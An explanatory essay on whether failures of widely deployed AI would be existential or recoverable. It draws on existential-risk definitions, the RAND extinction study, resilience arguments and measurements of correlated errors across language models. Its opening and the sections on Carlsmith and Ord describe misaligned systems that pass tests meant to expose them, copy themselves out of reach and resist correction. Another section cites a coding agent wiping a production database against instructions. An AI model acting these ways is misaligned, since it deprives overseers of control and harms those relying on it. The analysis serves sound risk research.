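# Could failures of widely deployed AI be existential, or would they be recoverable?

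## What would make an AI failure existential rather than recoverable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale in two ways. A single, extraordinarily capable system could act against human interests, or ordinary systems in use everywhere could fail together or serve many people's bad purposes at once. Much of the writing on how AI could ruin humanity's future concerns the first possibility. People disagree about whether the second could also ruin it, and two imagined cases show where they disagree.

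Suppose that several thousand hospitals use the same AI model to read chest scans, and an update makes it miss a common kind of tumour. Patients die who would have lived. Eventually a doctor or a statistician notices the missing diagnoses, the supplier withdraws the update, and the hospitals start rechecking the scans. The model does nothing to stop them. Now suppose that a far more capable system has goals its developers didn't intend, and works to keep them. It passes the tests that should expose it, copies itself to machines outside its developers' reach, and counters each attempt to correct it. Sceptics hold that broad failures resemble the hospital case, so people would notice them, fix them and recover. Others reply that even when no AI is resisting correction, a failure can happen too fast for people to fix or disable the people who would fix it.

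The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both misleading medical advice and loss of control as malfunctions, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The summary also says that regaining control could be expensive or impossible, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

### Existential and global catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*). The shortest definition now in common use is from *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), which defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom's later definition covers either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. *Concepts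 of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Extinction would also destroy humanity's potential, and Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent life that began on Earth.

Humanity could lose its potential in three ways. The first is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level for good. The third is a permanent bad order, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to make itself impossible to remove. For Ord, in all three cases humanity gets "locked into a bad set of futures".

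A global catastrophe is a looser idea than an existential one. It means a loss of life or wellbeing on a world scale, and researchers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people. Humanity might still recover from it. Ord does not count even "new dark ages" as existential, terrible as they would be, because they fall short of permanent destruction. The distinction matters in practice because people usually learn to handle dangerous technology by trial and error. Societies can learn this way from early, broad AI failures if they can recover from them, but an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

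### Three senses of recovery

Humanity's recovery from an AI failure can mean repair, rebuilding or regaining control. Repair means restoring a service, as when hospitals get a working scan reader back. Rebuilding means restoring civilisation after a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that rebuilding need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, so long as survivors regain the capacities that a viable human future requires. Regaining control means restoring human power over decisions that have passed to AI systems or to whoever commands them.

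An AI failure can be recoverable in one sense but not in others. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety lab Apollo Research, cite a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Regaining control of the system was simple, but restoring the data depends on whether somebody kept a copy. They illustrate the distinction with a row of falling dominoes, which a person can stop partway without standing the fallen pieces back up.

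An AI failure could be existential because people permanently lose control or because they lose the means to rebuild, and either can happen without the other. Under a permanent AI-run order, power stations and hospitals might work better than they do now, but no human could change the rules. After a collapse, the survivors might be in full control of their own affairs, with every AI system shut down for lack of electricity, and still be unable to rebuild.

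Official definitions of "loss of control" mix these senses. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the phrase includes losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers the wiped database. The International AI Safety Report uses the phrase only when there is "no clear path to regaining control", which was far from true of the database. Stix and colleagues conclude that AI systems already on the market could meet the first definition but hardly the second. Readers can therefore infer very little about permanence from a headline about AI "out of control".

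### Breadth and capability

A breadth-driven failure is harm that comes from how widely people use AI systems, regardless of how capable any one system is. If a navigation app wrongly marks a side street as open, misleading one driver is a nuisance, but misleading ten thousand on the same evening can block a town. Capability-driven harm comes from what a particular system can do. This distinction differs from the one between frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, and non-frontier systems, the weaker, cheaper or older ones in wide use, because a company can sell its best model to everybody. Sienicki and Sienicki note that limited systems can be difficult to control when they operate at sufficient scale or feed into consequential decisions.

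Wide deployment can increase harm even when the technology is good. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two ways AI could cause more accidental harm than the status quo. AI might make more mistakes than the people it replaces but be adopted because it is cheaper. Or it might make fewer mistakes, but each one brings down a whole connected system where a human error would have stayed local. In the second case, the worst failures become more severe even as the average error rate falls, so judging safety by averages would miss the added risk.

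Whether an AI failure is recoverable depends largely on whether different systems fail together. A correlated error is a mistake that many systems make on the same case because they share a model, training data, a supplier or a method. Someone wrongly refused a loan by one bank can normally try another. But if both banks buy their credit scores from the same firm, the second bank's decision is not an independent check on the first.

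Mass misuse is harmful use of available AI by many people who do not coordinate. For example, thousands of sellers who each ask a chatbot for a few fake reviews can make an online shop's ratings worthless, though none of them planned that. The chatbot need not be faulty. Sienicki and Sienicki separate misuse from misalignment because a misused system may faithfully carry out a harmful purpose, whereas a misaligned system departs from its intended objectives or limits. The two problems have different causes and call for different remedies.

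An adversarial optimizer is an agent that searches for ways to defeat attempts to detect, stop or reverse what it is doing. A spammer, for example, rewords a message until it gets past the filter, and starts again when the filter improves. The capable system in the opening example does this with far more skill and against every safeguard at once.

Mass misuse falls somewhere between the opening cases. Each seller of fake reviews has intentions and may well try to dodge the shop's checks, so it is too strong to say that there is no adversary. But no agent pursues the total harm and adapts to keep it going.

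### Hazard, vulnerability and risk factors

Early catastrophe researchers tended to study hazards such as nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI one at a time, asking how bad each might be. Jehn and colleagues report that critics found this too simple and argued for splitting risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, as people who study floods and earthquakes do.

In the hospital case, the hazard is the faulty update, and exposure is the number of hospitals that installed it. Vulnerability is how much damage the fault does at each hospital, which varies a great deal. A hospital whose radiologists still check the scans may be disrupted for a week, while one that let its radiologists go may keep losing patients for months. Response depends on repair capacity, meaning the people, skills, tools, working services and authority available to correct the failure. The same faulty code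 can therefore cause minor or disastrous harm, and inspecting the code alone would not show which to expect.

Counting safeguards is not enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. For example, a backup supplier is of little use if it rents its computers from the company whose systems have gone down.

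Vulnerability also explains how an event can contribute to existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor*, which draws on Ord, defines a risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. A risk factor does this by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. War between great powers is a standard example. An AI example might be a flood of machine-written rumours that leaves people unwilling to believe health warnings. The rumours would not cause extinction themselves, but they would weaken the response to the next pandemic.

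A person can deny that any broad AI failure would itself be existential and still think that such failures add to existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) goes further with the hypothesis of accumulating risk, in which smaller AI-caused disruptions might wear down society's resilience until some trigger brings an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh observes that writers usually separate "social" from existential risks by their scope and by whether people could recover. Under this hypothesis, social risks could become existential.

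### The test of irreversibility

The definitions yield a test. A broad failure is existential only if it contains some step that nobody left to act can undo.

A failure needs more than an irreversible step to be existential. Every death in the hospital case is irreversible, but the case is not existential. The step must also determine humanity's whole future: the last people die, survivors permanently lose the means to rebuild, or an order takes hold that no one under it can remove. Those left to act include later generations, so a collapse that the survivors' great-grandchildren could reverse counts as recoverable, even if the century in between is terrible.

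Whether a failure counts as recoverable depends on how strictly one reads "can" in the claim that it can be undone. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with around a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. Taken literally, the test would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because someone might undo it. Greaves thinks it should still count, and that seems right. Almost nothing is strictly impossible to reverse, so it is more useful to ask whether a realistic way back remains and how likely people are to find it. The answer will usually be a probability, and observers will have to estimate it without hindsight. Greaves notes that shortly after a takeover, nobody could know with certainty that it was permanent.

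Waiting does not settle the matter. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not prove permanence, any more than great severity does. A claim that a loss is permanent needs an account of why the routes back are closed. They set out the bookkeeping in one line:

$$p_{\text{existential}} = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - Q_{\text{cat}}) + P(E \cap C^c)$$

Here $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe $C$ caused through AI, and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability that humanity, given that catastrophe, avoids every permanent outcome. The last term is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome $E$ without such a catastrophe, for instance through a slow loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but one puts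 $Q_{\text{cat}}$ at 99% and the other at 90%. The first term is then 0.1% for one and 1% for the other, a tenfold difference due entirely to their views on recovery. Someone who doubts that broad failures would be existential can therefore accept a fairly high $p_{\text{cat}}$ and argue that $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is high, but they would also need to argue separately that the last term is small.

A safety measure that mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes will lower $Q_{\text{cat}}$ even as total risk falls, because the catastrophes that remain are the worse ones. Total risk is therefore the better figure for judging whether the measure helped.

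How large a disaster is, how much suffering it causes and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. A disaster could kill billions and leave survivors able to rebuild. A tyranny could inflict terrible suffering for ten years and then fall. A large, healthy and prosperous population could permanently lose its say over the future with almost no deaths. Bales cites a much smaller example, the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is a serious sum for a health service, but we can't tell from it whether the damage was permanent.

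Researchers who accept the distinction still find it hard to measure. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to compare. They plotted the 12 on a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how difficult the harm would be to interrupt. Because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail about persistence, they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, judging the two roughly equivalent for these cases. This put every point on a diagonal, with the costliest scenarios appearing as the most persistent. The graph therefore cannot show an enormous failure that people could stop quickly, or a less damaging one that they could not.

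## Why would the absence of an adversary leave room to recover?

Sceptics about broad failures have in mind the very case that such a graph leaves out, an enormous failure that people stop quickly. They expect people to stop it because nothing is working to keep it going. Spelled out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A mere error does not attack the means of correcting it.
2. It shows itself, because it does visible harm and nobody is hiding it.
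3. Enough repair capacity survives the failure.
4. People can undo the damage in time, before any of it settles humanity's future for good.

If all four are true of a failure, it is not existential, however many people it hurts. They are easy to believe in the hospital case. The faulty scan reader keeps missing the same kind of tumour, so the fault doesn't change while engineers work on it, and a fix that works will keep working. The missed tumours later cause illness and death, which hospitals count. The radiologists, the older software and the supplier's engineers are all still available, so the hospitals can soon restore the service.

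The absence of an adversary supports the first premise more than the others. It also makes errors more likely to be noticed, since nobody is destroying the evidence, though an error can still stay hidden because nobody thought to look for it. Whether repair capacity survives and whether people can act in time depend on how much the failure destroys and how fast. An event with no intent behind it can destroy a great deal, as the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did. A sceptic therefore can't show that a failure would be recoverable just by pointing out that there is no adversary.

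The premises also have to all be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic is 99% sure of each one, given that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then $0.99^4$, or about 96%. The chance of permanent loss is therefore at most about 4%, and it could be lower because people may recover even when a premise fails. They might stumble on a hidden error, or rebuild their repair capacity from very little. But a risk of up to 4% is alarming when humanity's whole future is at stake, so the sceptic needs either much more confidence in the premises or good reason to expect recovery even if one fails.

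### What an adversary adds

An adversary threatens all four premises. Suppose someone has deliberately tampered with the hospitals' scan reader. They could make it miss tumours only in patients who rarely come back for a second scan, so that the death statistics barely change. They could wait to act until the radiologists are on strike. When the supplier releases a fix, the attacker could study it and find another way in. Then they could attack whatever still works, such as the backup copies or the one hospital that never installed the update.

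An adversary can hide, choose the worst moment to strike, adapt to each fix, and go after survivors. The choice of moment alone can defeat safeguards that would rarely all be down by chance. If three independent safeguards are each down 1% of the time, about one random fault in a million will occur when all three are down. But an adversary who can disable two of them only has to wait until the third is down, which happens for one hour in every hundred. Even without an adversary, the one-in-a-million figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not if they share a supplier.

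Writers on power-seeking AI put this difference at the centre of their case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about systems that make and carry out plans, accurately understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering and persuasion. Such a system would have reason to resist correction whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach once the system is switched off. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is dangerous and hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to obstruct the cleanup.

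In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly imagines an AI that hides thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, ready to continue if people remove the original. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten from misaligned AI and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. One reason to rate the two risks so differently is that a nuclear war ends, and the survivors would not necessarily have an intelligent enemy hunting them afterwards.

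This is a good reason to single out misaligned AI. But even if an adversary makes recovery much harder, people might still fail to recover without one. A crisis that does not start with an adversarial AI can also involve an adversary. Human attackers can use a weaker system that has no hostile intent of its own, and a system that was only faulty when the crisis began might become adversarial during it.

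### The RAND extinction study

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined what an AI would have to do to kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer gave a shorter account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

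They examined three threats and reached a different conclusion on each:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the explosions could not reach everybody, the fires would put up less ash than the dinosaurs' asteroid did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Engineered disease.** They could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a press article that quotes the report at length.
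- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Here they found a real extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. The researchers could not say what part AI would play in this.

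The sceptical reading of the study relies heavily on the figures for survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million. Vermeer's team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be lethal enough, but it would be harder to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

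But these figures don't show where the survivors would be. If a 99.99% lethal disease struck evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred people left and a town of ten thousand would have one. There could be enough survivors in total to revive the species, but spread so thinly that most of them would never meet.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had four things: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it. An ordinary AI system in wide use might well control physical systems, but it would not have the objective of causing extinction, and it would have no reason to hide or to pursue survivors. Vermeer therefore writes that "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could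 happen by accident", while allowing that someone might build an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to.

AI's need for human maintainers also limits the damage an accident could do. According to the report, once enough people had died, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down", and a malfunctioning AI would stop with it. This is somewhat reassuring, although the survivors would also lose electricity and communications.

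All this is decent evidence that a broad AI failure would not kill everyone directly, but weaker evidence that such a failure could not be existential, because the researchers asked only about extinction. As Vermeer says, "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us." The researchers did not examine whether an accident could lead to an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent bad order.

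The sceptic still has to answer the report's warning, quoted in The Sociable, that a much reduced population "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The risk of extinction could therefore be high even with enough survivors to continue the species. An ordinary drought or epidemic might kill those survivors without any adversary being involved, so the absence of an adversary is less reassuring if another catastrophe is likely anyway.

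In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory criticises the study on different grounds, arguing that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argues that an AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later, at its own pace. A commenter reasonably replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question. The Rotterdam example also concerns a deliberate takeover, so it gives no reason to think accidents are more dangerous.

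The Observatory also complains that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three methods. Similarly, a study of three scenarios cannot show that every possible accident is survivable, and Vermeer's statement covers only the scenarios the team examined, which were already well-known threats. The nuclear finding may also become outdated. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), notes that the finding depends on the safeguards in place "at present", and that the report says this could change if governments build AI into decisions about launching weapons.

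### The argument for resilience

The RAND team mostly asked how many people would be left, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect recovery because societies have practice at catching and correcting the failures of new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly, because people and organisations had to change how they worked. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it.

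Slow adoption helps with recovery because failures tend to appear while the stakes are still low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it more consequential work. They also give a real example, from the self-driving car industry. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. The more cautious Waymo pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, but they compare only four companies, in an industry where crashes are easy to notice.

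Engineers can also design systems so that errors are easier to survive, without having to predict which error will occur. A fail-safe returns a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts operations when some measure crosses a limit. Under the principle of least privilege, each system gets access only to what its task requires, which limits what a fault in it can damage. Engineers can also make important actions reversible.

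Narayanan and Kapoor call the wider policy "resilience", a term they take from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It means acting before a disaster so that people can limit the damage when one comes. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of AI failures, more technical expertise in government and better tools for defenders. They also want competition among AI suppliers, because when many applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed many computers to worms in the 2000s.

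In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point to how people dealt with those worms. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Nobody restricted access to computers. The precedent is encouraging, although hospitals, banks and power companies depend on computers more now than they did then.

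Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's concessions bear directly on the four premises. They accept that a company might be so big that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and give the example of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They treat this as a problem of concentrated power more than of AI accidents, but the failure would still result from how widely the AI was deployed. They also concede that harm is not always clear enough to act on. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, but researchers still dispute what social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

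*AI as Normal Technology* leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it can't settle whether the nuclear safeguards in the RAND study will last. It accepts that some of its own remedies, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The paper describes what it takes to be the median outcome, but existential risk concerns unlikely outcomes, and a person could agree with that description and still worry about the worst 1%. It says slower harms, such as the loss of social trust, are "unlikely to be existential" but offers little argument for this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the paper should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones.

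Other critics dispute particular forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists both predictions among those that have proved false or soon will, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about how fast the labour market will change. For broad failures, the pace of adoption matters more than either forecast, because slower adoption gives people more time to notice a fault before everyone depends on the system.

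The evidence on the speed of adoption has shifted. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and named the adoption rate as a key thing to watch. In December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky wrote in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption was outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, the argument from slow adoption is weakest in the sectors where a failure would most damage the capacity for repair.

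Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the defences are ready. In their essay on government intervention, they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that attackers, unlike companies, can adopt a new tool without slow organisational change. Resilience needs many public bodies to legislate, spend and share information. They think the American federal government is bad at this and call its record on resilience underwhelming.

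Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026, with Rishi Bommasani), keeps their central claim but puts more weight on the work left to do. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but say these need serious reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Narayanan had been more cheerful in his slides for a talk on the 2025 essay, where he wrote, "We have work to do but we're on track."

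The resilience position is less reassuring than it may first appear, because Kapoor and colleagues recommend that society build the capacity to recover but do not report that it already has enough. A sceptic can use their account of how recovery works, but needs separate evidence that the people, tools and institutions will be in place when a failure happens.

### Evidence that would defeat each premise

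Nobody can point to a past existential failure, because nobody could study one properly after it happened. Evidence against the premises therefore has to come from smaller failures, experiments and models of how systems depend on one another.

The claim that an error does not attack the means of correction would fail if errors often disabled their own remedies by accident. A fault might knock out the network engineers need to send the fix, or affect both an AI system and the second AI that checks its work. One such incident would show that this can happen, but it would challenge doubts that a failure could be permanent only if it left no other way to reach the controls.

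The best evidence against the claim that errors become noticeable would be a serious fault that went undetected through years of wide use while competent people were looking for it. Long-running disputes over the cause of a visible harm would also count, because people can't fix a fault they can't agree on. The sceptic could fairly answer that a harm large enough to threaten civilisation would be hard to overlook, though that answer works better for sudden failures than for gradual ones.

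A hospital or a power company can test part of the premise about repair capacity in advance by switching off its AI systems for a week and seeing whether the staff cope. If most organizations in a sector could not cope, and the firms that would help them relied on the same systems, the premise would be doubtful for that sector. A threat to humanity's future would require a much wider failure, because help can normally come from places that the failure did not reach. Repair capacity would have to fail in most of the world at once, or the loss would have to spread from one region to the next faster than outsiders could restore that capacity.

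The claim that people can undo the damage in time depends partly on how fast the damage grows. If it doubles every day and a fix takes ten days, the damage will be about a thousand times larger when the fix arrives. People might still recover, since a small loss multiplied by a thousand may be moderate. To refute the claim, someone would have to identify an irreversible step that the failure completes before people can stop it.

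## How often do widely used AI systems make the same mistakes?

Organisations that use AI can protect one another when their systems make different mistakes. If one hospital's software misreads a kind of scan and a neighbouring hospital's software gets it right, doctors can spot the difference, and the neighbour can help. If both misread it in the same way, doctors have no difference to spot and the neighbour can't help. So the chance of noticing and repairing a broad failure depends partly on how often different AI systems go wrong on the same cases.

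### What correlation does to the worst case

Suppose that 100 organisations use AI to decide the same case, and each errs 1% of the time. The expected number of errors is 1, however closely the errors are related. Correlation changes the spread around that average. If $N$ organisations each err with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two organisations' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the variance of the number of errors is

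$$p(1-p)\,[N + N(N-1)\rho]$$

If errors are independent, the number of organisations that err has a variance of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the chance that ten or more err together is below one in ten million. At $\rho = 0.3$, the variance is about 30 and the standard deviation about 5.5. If all 100 use one identical system, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together and a 99% chance that none fails.

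Correlation therefore makes both disasters and perfect results more common. All 100 organisations would get the case right only 37% of the time if they were independent, compared with 99% if they were identical. A regulator who watched the identical systems for a year without a failure could easily conclude that they were safer than independent ones.

### Where shared errors come from

The simplest source of shared mistakes is many products using the same model. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, and the top three cloud providers served more than 80% of the industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73%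 of the cloud providers firms named, and the top three model providers for 44% of the model providers named. These figures indicate how many firms could share an error, but not how many do, because two banks with the same supplier may use different models for different jobs.

Models from different suppliers can also resemble one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this is because developers train their models on much the same public internet, refine them with similar methods based on human ratings, and build them on similar designs. The study compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the resemblance, because an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, however differently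 they reasoned.

Developers also copy one model's behaviour into another by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes how this creates chains of models, sometimes by accident, because the web pages developers collect contain more and more machine-written text. A student can learn its teacher's mistakes directly from the answers. It can also pick up traits from answers that seem unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and called subliminal learning. In an example from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, collect its answers to unrelated questions, and train a student on them. The student may then favour cats too.

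According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a "student" model trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model can pick up the teacher's traits, including harmful ones, even after researchers remove every meaningful trace of them from the data. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. Researchers planted most of these traits on purpose, so the experiments show that a hidden fault could spread this way, but not how often that happens.

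### Measurements of shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the average was 60%, against the 33% that random choice would give. For 349 models on a harder set, mostly with nine wrong options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

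However, random choice is a weak baseline, because people and models both pick some wrong answers more often than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that corrects for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they instead match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5 on the simplest form of the measure. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model was. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from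 other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such results mean, because models may fail the same questions just because those questions are hard. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own results, so a blind spot shared by every model would make the affected questions look hard. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise, and it reappeared as they added more varied models. They concluded that the models in the harder set do share errors beyond what difficulty explains, and that nobody can yet tell for the other set.

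Even if AI systems make the same mistakes because some cases are hard, they can still fail together. For example, 100 hospitals could all misread the same scan because it is a hard one. The cause does matter for the remedy, because buying a different model won't help with a case that is hard for every model.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time on one set, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlations among frontier models. However, the paper measured difficulty by the errors of much weaker models, and the average correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a weaker judge's was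 only 0.07. Weak models' errors may therefore be a poor measure of what is hard for strong models, so this result only partly answers Jo and colleagues.

Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of independent judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which uses the same factor as the variance formula above. By this measure, the 100 organisations with $\rho = 0.3$ count as about three independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, which classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applied it to forecasts by copies of a single model.

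| Study | Systems compared | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

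The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Averages can also mislead, because Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable. People also share mistakes, but less than these models do. Kohli's effective number for human annotators on the same task was 5.8.

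### From test questions to failures in the world

None of these studies observed organisations failing at the same time. In a test, every model gets the same question, but two hospitals using the same scan reader see different patients, so their ordinary mistakes fall on different days. Mistakes would coincide only if something reached every organisation at once, such as a faulty update or a new kind of case that appears everywhere, like an unfamiliar disease. The measurements show that models from different suppliers might well make the same mistake on the new disease, but not how often such events happen or how much harm would follow.

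Kim and colleagues ran a slightly more realistic test, a simulated job market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not all be error. A person whom every employer's software rejects is shut out even if the rejections arrive over a year.

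Software offers a more direct test because programs can be run on the same inputs to see whether they fail together. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million random inputs and found 429 on which at least two failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

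Even so, redundancy helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Backups that share some faults are therefore worth having, but multiplying their failure rates together will badly overestimate the protection.

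### When the checker makes the same mistake

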